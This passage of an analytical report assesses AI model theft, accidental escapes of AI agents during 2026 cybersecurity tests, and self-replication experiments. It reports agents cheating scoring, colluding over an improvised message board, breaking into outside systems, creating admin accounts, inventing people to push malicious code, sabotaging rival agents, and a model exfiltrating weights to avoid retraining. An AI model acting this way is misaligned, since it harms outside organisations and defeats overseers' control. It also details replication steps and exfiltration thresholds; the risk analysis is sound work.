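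The size of a frontier model gives its owner some protection against theft. At two bytes per parameter, a model as large as GLM-5.3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes. If the developer's systems block anyone who sends out more than one gigabyte an hour, a thief staying under that limit would need about 63 days to copy the model. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter would reduce this to 16 days, and a model with 9 billion parameters would take only 18 hours at two bytes each. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025 as one of its defenses against theft.

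The best-known thefts from AI companies involved information other than the models themselves. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and read employees' discussions, but hadn't reached the systems where the company builds its models. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software. Neither case shows that an outsider has stolen a complete frontier model. That is only weakly reassuring, because a government that had stolen one would want to keep it secret, and the developer might never find out.

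Better security would most help protect the frontier model in a data centre. It would also protect the commercial agent's underlying model, though not against customers who misuse their accounts. It would do almost nothing about the small self-replicating system, because its maker can download published weights.

### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave other AI developers and companies access through Project Glasswing, an alliance for testing security. AISI tested the model on the same simulated company network that it later used for open-weight models. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's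 *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A newer version succeeded in six of ten the following month.

The public waited about two months for a model of this class, until Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, in June. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the government had approved, according to Ghaffary and Eastland. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI restricted only the most advanced hacking functions. Both companies required organizations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws.

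Z.ai restricted access to GLM-5.3 only temporarily. It announced the model on August 14, let selected security partners test it, and planned to release the weights two weeks later. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the company published them on August 25, three days early. A delay with a fixed end date is useful for repairing flaws, but it pressures testers to finish on time. The delay would have been a stronger safeguard if Z.ai had said beforehand which results would stop the release.

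The tests mattered because Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws and had unintentionally made it better at exploiting them too. Its score on a test of exploiting flaws was 54.4 percent, up from 24.4 percent for the previous version. A developer that tests only for the skills it meant to improve could release a model without knowing it had gained a dangerous one.

GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and less than three months after Mythos 5. Anyone could download it, and in Z.ai's tests it matched Mythos 5 at finding known flaws. It did not match Mythos 5 at exploiting them, a test on which Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. Open-weight models also trailed on AISI's simulated network, where the best one tested by July had only matched Claude Opus 4.5.

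The restrictions therefore gave defenders a few months in one skill and longer in others. That helps a software company that can patch its software in time, but a television box that no longer receives updates will be just as vulnerable when the open model is released.

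## Judging the chance of accidental deployment

In an accidental deployment, an AI system acts somewhere nobody intended. For example, an agent in a hacking test might break into a real company's server instead of the mock one its testers had set up. Guarding a model's weights doesn't prevent this kind of damage, because the model does it while running.

Such an accident can go through three stages. The system escapes when it reaches outside systems, establishes itself when it can keep running there even if its developer shuts down the original, and spreads when it copies itself from there to other systems. An agent that breaks into a database and stops when its test ends has escaped but hasn't established itself. Stolen passwords and small programs left on a server make a later break-in easier, but they count as establishment only if the system can keep working without its original host.

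### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, deliberately released a worm onto the early internet, but he wanted it to spread slowly and unnoticed. To avoid overloading a machine, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there and usually quit if it found one. Morris expected some administrators to fake a running copy to protect their machines, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven.

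According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, Morris underestimated how often the worm would check each machine for an existing copy. If a machine is checked 70 times in an evening, the one-in-seven rule leaves about ten extra copies on it, and each of those starts checking other machines. Morris had also expected the copies to be cleared when people shut down their computers every week or two, but they built up within hours. Computers slowed down or crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centers. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, is a rough guess.

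Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The worm went through all three stages, and after the launch it needed nothing more from Morris or his computer.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers, called sandboxes, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. They weren't supposed to access the internet or communicate with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says agents had already begun to do both during training in May, when an agent that was missing a file left a note for other agents in a shared software store.

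Most of the agents involved in July were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198. Many agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but reasoned that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how agents found their answers, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

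About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also left some of the servers running a program that kept fetching new instructions.

This gave the agents a foothold, but the models were still running on OpenAI's computers. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. OpenAI's account of the intrusion lists stolen credentials, data and source code, but no model weights. OpenAI says it removed the footholds it knew of on its own systems, including 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The agents escaped, but there is no sign that a self-sustaining copy remained.

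On July 19, agents using a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's shared store, and used them to regain administrator access. An operator who stops every running agent can therefore face the same intrusion again if later agents find keys or code left by earlier ones.

The outside investigation can't confirm that OpenAI removed everything. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine the cleanup. They spent six days at the company and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI did hire the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

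### Anthropic's models and the package on 15 systems

Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations in six of those runs. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests had left the internet connection open.

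One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. PyPI's automatic checks then removed the package.

The 15 systems aren't evidence of spread, because each had fetched the package from the registry and none passed it on. The package also didn't contain the model. In the other two incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and data from a company with the same name as its imaginary target, and an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic found that Claude hadn't copied itself out in any of the three incidents, so none went further than escape.

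The first search missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI had a similar accident while comparing seven models on two simulated networks. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. This counts as escape because AISI hadn't meant the agents to act against outsiders, even though they didn't have to break out of a sandbox to do so.

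In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped every run within an hour.

AISI and GitHub then removed what the agents had left on the site. But as at OpenAI, later agents had already found and used some of it, in this case accounts and instructions that one agent had left for others working on the same task. AISI doesn't report any copy of a model outside its systems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organization disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

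### Claude agents with conflicting orders

All of these agents had been given a hacking task, but ordinary work can also lead to sabotage. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model were told to rewrite one program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model it tested.

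Because their orders were incompatible, the agents got in one another's way, and they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and disguised some of their code as another agent's work. Nobody had asked the agents for malware, but they produced what Anthropic calls "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware".

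In 98 percent of the runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed on a truce, though sometimes only after one had locked out the others. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, agents deleted their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

The sabotage code replicated, but Claude didn't, and the fight took place on machines that Anthropic had provided for it, so this wasn't an escape. But behavior that Anthropic had seen in real use inspired the experiment, and two departments of a company could create the same conditions by giving their agents contradictory orders.

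| Event | Escape | Establishment | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Yes, by a deliberate launch | Yes | Yes, much faster than planned |
| OpenAI's agents | Yes | Footholds, but no known copy of a model | No |
| Anthropic's models | Yes | No, though a package ran on 15 systems | No |
| AISI's tests | Yes | Accounts and files, but no known copy of a model | No |
| Claude agents with conflicting orders | No | Sabotage code on a test server | Sabotage code only, within the test |

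### How small chances add up

An escape can be very unlikely in any one run and still be likely over a year of testing. If each run independently has a chance p of leading to an escape, the chance that none of n runs does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000, then 10,000 runs give about a 63 percent chance of at least one escape.

| Chance per run | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs | 1 million runs |
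|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

A vendor that makes its agent ten times safer and then sells ten times as many runs is therefore back where it started.

A system that never escapes in testing may still escape when it is run many more times. If a developer sees no escapes in 10,000 independent runs, it can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 300 escapes.

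To estimate the chance of spread, an assessor has to multiply the chance of escape by the chances of the later stages. Suppose that one escape in 100 leads to establishment, and one established system in ten copies itself onward. If the chance of escape is one in 10,000, the chance of spread is one in 10 million per run, or 0.1 percent over 10,000 runs. Those two fractions are invented, and the incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about the real ones. Anthropic and AISI together found 17 runs with escapes and reported no establishment in any of them. Even if the 17 were independent, that result would be compatible with a chance of establishment as high as 16 percent.

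### Why test rates can't simply go into the formula

Anthropic's first count of six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which would give a 35 percent chance of at least one escape over 10,000 runs. AISI's 10 in 122 is about one in 12, which would make an escape more likely than not within nine runs. These rates differ almost 2,000-fold because AISI gave every agent internet access and a hard task, while Anthropic counted all the runs in which it thought a model might have got online. The rate also varied by model. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35.

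The testers measured these rates after switching off safeguards and telling the agents to attack something, so the rates don't describe any product that customers use. OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and harness from its products, and found in preliminary experiments that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. A 100-fold reduction would lower a rate of one in 10,000 to one in a million, and the chance of at least one escape over 10,000 runs from 63 percent to 1 percent.

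But commercial agents have internet access and working passwords by design, and customers may run them millions of times. The 100-fold figure also comes from a hacking test, so it may not apply to an agent that pays invoices. An assessor needs a rate measured with the product's own safeguards, permissions and typical tasks.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which they weren't in any of the incidents. One cause can affect many runs. Four of the six runs that Anthropic first found hit the same company because they all used the same imaginary target, which had a real company's name. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's multi-agent experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name.

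When escapes share a cause, accidents are less frequent but larger. Suppose 10,000 runs are split into 100 batches of 100, and each batch has a one in 10,000 chance of a fault that lets all its agents out. The average number of escaped agents is one, the same as if each run had an independent one in 10,000 chance of an escape. But the chance of any escape falls from 63 percent to 1 percent, and when one happens, 100 agents get out together. A security team that has planned for one stray agent may not cope with 100.

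Runs can also make later escapes more likely. At OpenAI, an agent that found a way out could post it on the message board for hundreds of others. Once that happens, p rises, so a rate measured before the first escape will be too low.

### What raises the chance

The most common cause was a test that didn't work the way its designers thought it did. Anthropic's models had an internet connection that neither the company nor its contractor knew about. At AISI, a mistake in some prompts led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the task within its limits. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules. But agents also broke rules in some runs where they had workable instructions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

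Broad permissions let an agent's bad decision become a real break-in. AISI's agents needed the internet only to download tools, but they could use it for anything. OpenAI gave many of its test agents the same login to the shared software store, which let them exchange messages there. Broad access is also becoming normal outside testing. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of agents, notes that developers increasingly give them direct access to files, commands and outside services.

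Training can also reward a model for succeeding by any means. OpenAI found that an agent meant to recreate a hidden program from its outputs had instead broken into where the program was stored and copied it. The agent received a high reward, which made similar behavior more likely. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the model's later behavior. Anthropic looked for a cause in its own training data and found no single one.

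Long runs add to the risk. OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. An agent that gets credit for reporting that a task is impossible has less reason to keep looking for a way around the rules.

### Were these only test failures?

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) stressed that OpenAI's test did "not reflect normal deployment conditions", because the usual safeguards were off. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and its later checks suggest the filters on its public models would have stopped the three incidents it first reported. All three organizations have since tightened their test environments.

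This is a good argument against using the test rates to predict what commercial agents will do, but a weaker argument that the problem is over, partly because the organizations were slow to catch it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. An internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. After another alert on June 27, staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI repaired the system in early July, but agents were back on the internet by July 8. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

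Anthropic took about seven months to discover its earliest incident, and the first two affected organizations it reached hadn't noticed anything. AISI was much faster, but its report says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

The repairs are also incomplete. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behavior matches what their developers intend), because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's written reasoning would also have led one of Anthropic's new monitors to wrongly treat the attack as simulated.

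In a simulated version of a similar task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply to real systems. The results still suggest that closing the internet connection would have prevented the incidents, and that another connection left open by mistake could lead to an attack.

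Developers will also keep running such tests, because they need to know what a model can do before they release it, so the most capable models will keep spending time with their safeguards off. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That is a guess. So far, escapes have happened repeatedly at careful organizations, but they haven't been shown to lead to establishment and spread.

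### Which systems could go further

The commercial autonomous agent is run most often and has the widest permissions, so it has the most chances to escape. It stops working when the vendor closes its account, unless it has found another account. OpenAI's agents collected 14 exposed Hugging Face logins from the internet, which suggests that finding a usable account may not be the hardest step for an API-based replicator.

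The data centre that runs a frontier model already has the hardware to run more copies of it, so an assessor should check whether agents could start unauthorized copies there. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. That cluster supported the agents' virtual computers, and OpenAI hasn't said that the agents used it to run extra copies of a model.

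The small self-replicating system would be run the least often, since only researchers and perhaps a few criminals would build one. But because it carries its own weights, a single test with an open internet connection could lead to all three stages. Its testers should therefore physically disconnect the machines instead of relying on software settings or on telling the model that it is offline.

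## What experiments on AI self-replication have shown

Several research groups have tested AI self-replication on closed networks. Outside a laboratory, a self-replicating AI system would have to find a machine, get into it, install a working model and leave the new copy able to repeat the process. Every experiment so far has skipped at least one of these steps or made it easier than it would be in practice. To interpret a result such as an 81 percent replication rate, an assessor therefore needs to know which steps the researchers skipped or made easier.

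### Testing each skill separately

RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of tests, covers a wide range of skills but scores them separately rather than in one continuous attempt. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues split the four abilities it measures into 86 tasks in 20 families. The institute gave the tasks to seven frontier models. The models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by finding their way around a cloud provider's website, but struggled to install themselves on new computers and to keep their access. One task in this weaker area required an agent to copy itself across a network of machines, then tested whether the copy could do the same.

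Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, according to Air and colleagues. The score counts a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model with a 7 percent chance of success per attempt would therefore pass more often than not, if the attempts are independent. A high score is good evidence that a model can sometimes complete a task, but not that it would succeed on its first try on a stranger's computer.

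Black and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. AISI later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, a figure that Air and colleagues cite. This doesn't mean a 2025 model had a 60 percent chance of replicating. If replication took four independent steps and a model completed each 60 percent of the time, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time.

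### Copying with access already granted

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process instead, and first reported success in December 2024. For a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues gave 32 open-weight models the same general-purpose harness and told each one to replicate, without explaining how. The model had to move its weights and code to another machine, work out which software was missing, install it and start the copy. Each model had ten trials.

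Eleven of the 32 succeeded. The success rate rose from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. Size was not the only factor, since a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters also reached 70 percent. These rates are rough because they come from only ten trials each. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 93 percent, and a model that failed all ten times might still succeed one time in four.

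The results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models on separate replication tasks and found little risk. Pan and colleagues point out that the companies published few details of their harnesses, and that a model can fail in one set-up and succeed in a slightly different one. But the Fudan test left out some of the hardest steps. As Air and colleagues note, the models already had access to the target. It was a virtual machine on the researchers' own server, so no model had to find a victim, break in or pay for hosting. A trial counted as a success once the copy was running and answered queries, whether or not it could make another copy.

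Pan and colleagues also describe models that learned of a plan to shut them down and copied themselves without being told to, and models that avoided shutdown. In the shutdown-avoidance test, the researchers had instructed the model to avoid termination, so the result is evidence that the model could do so, but little evidence of what a model would do unprompted.

### Breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research added the break-in in May 2026. They ran an agent in one container, a sealed-off software environment on a server. The target, in another container, ran a web application with one deliberately planted weakness. After a single prompt, the agent had to find the weakness, take control of the target and install a working model and harness there without human help. A run counted as successful if the new copy answered a request.

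The published rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Adding those runs back makes a large difference for some models:

| Model | Successes, excluding refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
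| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0 of 127 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The rates that exclude refusals better indicate what a criminal could do with an open-weight model, because a criminal can train the refusals away. The rates for all runs are more accurate for a hosted model whose refusals the vendor controls.

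The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen's weights instead of their own. Air and colleagues use the 81 percent figure as an upper estimate of what open-weight models will achieve as they approach Claude Opus 4.6's capabilities.

The researchers also recorded how far each run got. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but transferred the weights in only eight and got a copy to respond in two. Claude Opus 4.5 also took control every time and usually transferred the weights, but mostly failed to get the model working. Claude Opus 4.6 completed both steps in most runs. The rise from 6 to 81 percent in nine months therefore came from getting better at installing the model, a skill that many companies pay for. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers this rate of improvement the new part of the work.

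#### Copies that made copies

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could go on to replicate by itself. They started the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a rented server in Canada, with one prompt and three prepared targets, each with a different weakness. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy replicated to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy replicated to one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers ended the experiment.

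One complete chain shows that this can happen, but not that it would happen often. If each copy succeeded 33 percent of the time, as on the first target, three in a row would succeed about 4 percent of the time. The larger Qwen model did worse in separate tests of each stage, succeeding 19 percent of the time at the first target, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. At those rates, it would complete a chain about once in a thousand attempts. The falling rates don't show that copies get worse with each generation, because the targets differed and each copy had the same weights as the original.

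The researchers made replication easier in several ways. No firewall or monitoring software protected the targets, and each application stored login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. The agent already had its target's location. Each target also had a graphics processor large enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication in the wild is probably finding suitable machines that are also open to attack, which they didn't test.

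The experiments suggest that a self-replicating system could copy itself several times before a company detected it. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, but transfers of that size are routine at a company that runs AI models. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to figures from the security firm Mandiant cited by Air and colleagues. A spreading system might be found sooner than that, because most intruders try to stay quiet and each new copy would create another chance of discovery.

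### Spreading through a test network

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, described a worm that had to choose its own targets. They tested it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices such as printers. Each machine had weaknesses common in real company networks. The researchers released the worm 15 times and let it run for seven days each time without human help.

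On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4. Its longest line of descent was seven generations. The paper says that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70 percent. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, so it seems to be the share of identified weaknesses that the worm could exploit. The paper's figure for the share of machines that received a copy, 61.8 percent, is correct.

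A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop it by patching the flaws those attacks exploit. This worm worked out an attack for each machine and changed its approach when an attempt failed. It also read security notices during the attack and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended. A company that usually waits a month to install updates would have less protection against such a worm than against WannaCry, which relied on one set of flaws that already had a patch.

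The worm did this with an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics processor, but it depended heavily on its harness. An assessor who tested the same model with a plain harness could have concluded that the model was harmless.

The worm's 70 percent success rate was measured on machines that were all known to be vulnerable. If only one in five machines on a real network were vulnerable, the same success rate would mean infecting 14 percent of the network, and perhaps less because the worm would have fewer paths between machines. Only infected machines with a graphics processor ran the model, so not every infection produced a complete copy of the worm.

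The researchers gave the worm no way to hide. A real attacker would probably add one, though a real network might have people looking for intruders.

### Running on television boxes

All of these experiments used servers or graphics processors. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether a replicator could work without them, and tested parts of the problem separately.

#### Enough computing power

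One experiment used 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, bought for about $55 each, to run one of Google's Gemma models with 26 billion parameters. No single box could hold the model, so each held two of its layers, the stages through which it processes text, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.

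At that speed, a 300-word answer takes about 17 minutes. An agent that had to write 50,000 tokens to get into a new device and set up a copy would need about 36 hours, not counting the time to read the results of its commands. *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects parts of the process to take days on such hardware.

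Splitting a model across 15 devices also makes it fragile. If each device is online 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are online together only 46 percent of the time. A real replicator would need spare devices holding the same layers, so each copy would require more than 15.

The alternative is a model small enough to run on one box. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters at home on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as each of Anthropic's boxes. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. One evening's test is weak evidence, but a model that makes this kind of mistake would probably not get through a long installation on an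 unfamiliar device.

#### Installation on unfamiliar hardware

In a separate test, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters had to get a language model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. This is good evidence that small models can adapt to different machines, but many of the machines were powerful, including Apple computers, a gaming PC, and data-centre chips from Google and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware.

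Zhou and Freeman also let copies learn from notes their predecessors passed on about what had worked and what had failed. According to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian-language account of the research, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to 84 percent in later ones. The model's weights stayed the same, so a replicator could improve without new training, and defenders who measured its success rate early in an outbreak would underestimate its later success rate.

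#### Spread between devices

Zhou and Freeman ran the replication test on eight Android devices emulated by software in a data centre. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but didn't do so usefully.

The test did not require the system to break into the devices, which accepted commands without a password, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 was also far too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on each device. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. The system was therefore closer to an API-based replicator than to a weight-based one.

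In Palisade's results from May, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had already copied itself in a third of its runs, but onto easier targets. These were servers with 80 gigabytes of graphics memory, where standard software for running models works well, and most runs required only one copy. A model that can copy itself onto a data-centre server may still be unable to copy itself onto a television box, and then do it again seven times.

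### How soon a small model could do the whole job

GLM-5.2 has about 25 times as many parameters as the 30-billion-parameter models that a group of boxes could run. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

Other evidence gives a similar but less precise date. In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 roughly matched closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026. Adding Epoch AI's lag of six to twelve months for models that fit on one gaming card suggests that a model this small would match GLM-5.2 between May 2026 and February 2027. The date could be later, because the lag is probably longer for long tasks.

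Palisade's experiments also show improvement without an increase in model size. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model took control of the target in 9 of 25 runs but never produced a working copy. Its Qwen3.6 successor, which is the same size, took control in 25 of 31 runs and produced four working copies. Four successes are too few to establish a trend, but the result is consistent with the projection.

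Chris Canal, chief executive of EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have expected to start worrying in the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic might know more than he does about upcoming research. A difference of about six months matters little to a manufacturer whose television boxes will stay in homes for years.

Even a small model that reached GLM-5.2's level would face problems that Anthropic's test didn't include. It would have to get into devices that aren't deliberately left open, work at a fraction of a token per second and survive when owners unplug those devices. Assessors therefore shouldn't treat the end of 2026 as the date when a small replicator will appear.

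### Which objections the results answer

The experiments complement one another, but none combines all the hard parts:

| Experiment | Break-in | What the agent copied | Whether copies made copies | Where the copies ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Skipped | Its own weights | Not required | Virtual machines on a research server |
| Air and colleagues, Qwen models | Planted weaknesses | Its own weights | Yes, three in a row | Servers with large graphics processors |
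| Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT models | Planted weaknesses | Qwen's weights | Not tested | Servers with large graphics processors |
| Guan and colleagues | Planted weaknesses | Its own weights, where the machine could run them | Yes, up to seven generations | A mixed company network |
| Zhou and Freeman | Skipped | The weights of Llama 3.1 | Yes, directed by GLM-5.2 from another server | Emulated Android devices |

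Tom's Hardware correctly objects that Anthropic didn't show a small model replicating itself on consumer hardware, and no other experiment has shown this either. Palisade's Qwen models did copy their own weights, but they needed a graphics processor that costs far more than a television box.

Georgia Tech professor Michael Bailey told Engadget that the break-in in Anthropic's test was trivial. The agents in the Toronto and Palisade experiments had to find a way in, which partly addresses his criticism, but the researchers had made sure that one existed. How much these favorable conditions matter depends on the target. Criminals already take over millions of television boxes with conventional software, and a replicator could carry the same software. A well-run company that monitors its systems and installs updates promptly is a much harder target, and no experiment has measured how an AI replicator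 would do against one.

Bailey also thinks adaptability is less new than Anthropic suggests. Mirai, a botnet that knocked large parts of the internet offline in 2016, ran on routers and cameras with different kinds of chips. People had to adapt it to each kind, and Bailey accepts that having AI do this work would be new, but he didn't find Anthropic's demonstration compelling. The Toronto worm is stronger evidence, since it attacked Linux, Windows and small devices through different weaknesses and used flaws that were not in its model's training data. Bailey expects such systems to change "the economics between attackers and defenders" more than the kinds of attack that are possible. This fits the evidence well, since botnets could already do most of what a replicator would do, and the experiments suggest that replicators will need fewer skilled people.

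Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Geo News that running a small model on cheap TVs doesn't amount to a security crisis. Anthropic's figures partly support him. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that two million hijacked boxes would have about as much computing power as 40 specialized AI chips, so even a botnet the size of Kimwolf couldn't run AI on the scale of a data centre. But flooding a website with traffic takes many internet connections and almost no intelligence, so a slow, not very capable replicator could still do the kind of damage Kimwolf did for as long as it kept its devices.

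Martin's suspicion of vendor exaggeration is harder to test. Anthropic sells AI models and benefits when people think of AI as powerful and of Anthropic as careful. The Fudan and Toronto researchers have no AI models to sell, and their results support a similar conclusion. Anthropic also disclosed the facts that most weaken its case, including the missing passwords and the separate server for GLM-5.2. Only the end-of-2026 projection relies entirely on Anthropic's word, and it depends on the company's choice of tests and models.

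A further objection is that nearly all of these models were following instructions to replicate. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success rates rose. Air and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 percent. So the experiments give little reason to expect an ordinary commercial agent to start replicating on its own. The objection doesn't apply to criminals, who would instruct a model to replicate.

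Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, accepts that Anthropic's tests took place in controlled conditions but still worries about a worm that can improvise. His concern applies even if current success rates are low, because a person who launches a replicator can try again after each failure and needs only one attempt to succeed.

### Whether any self-replicating AI is already in the wild

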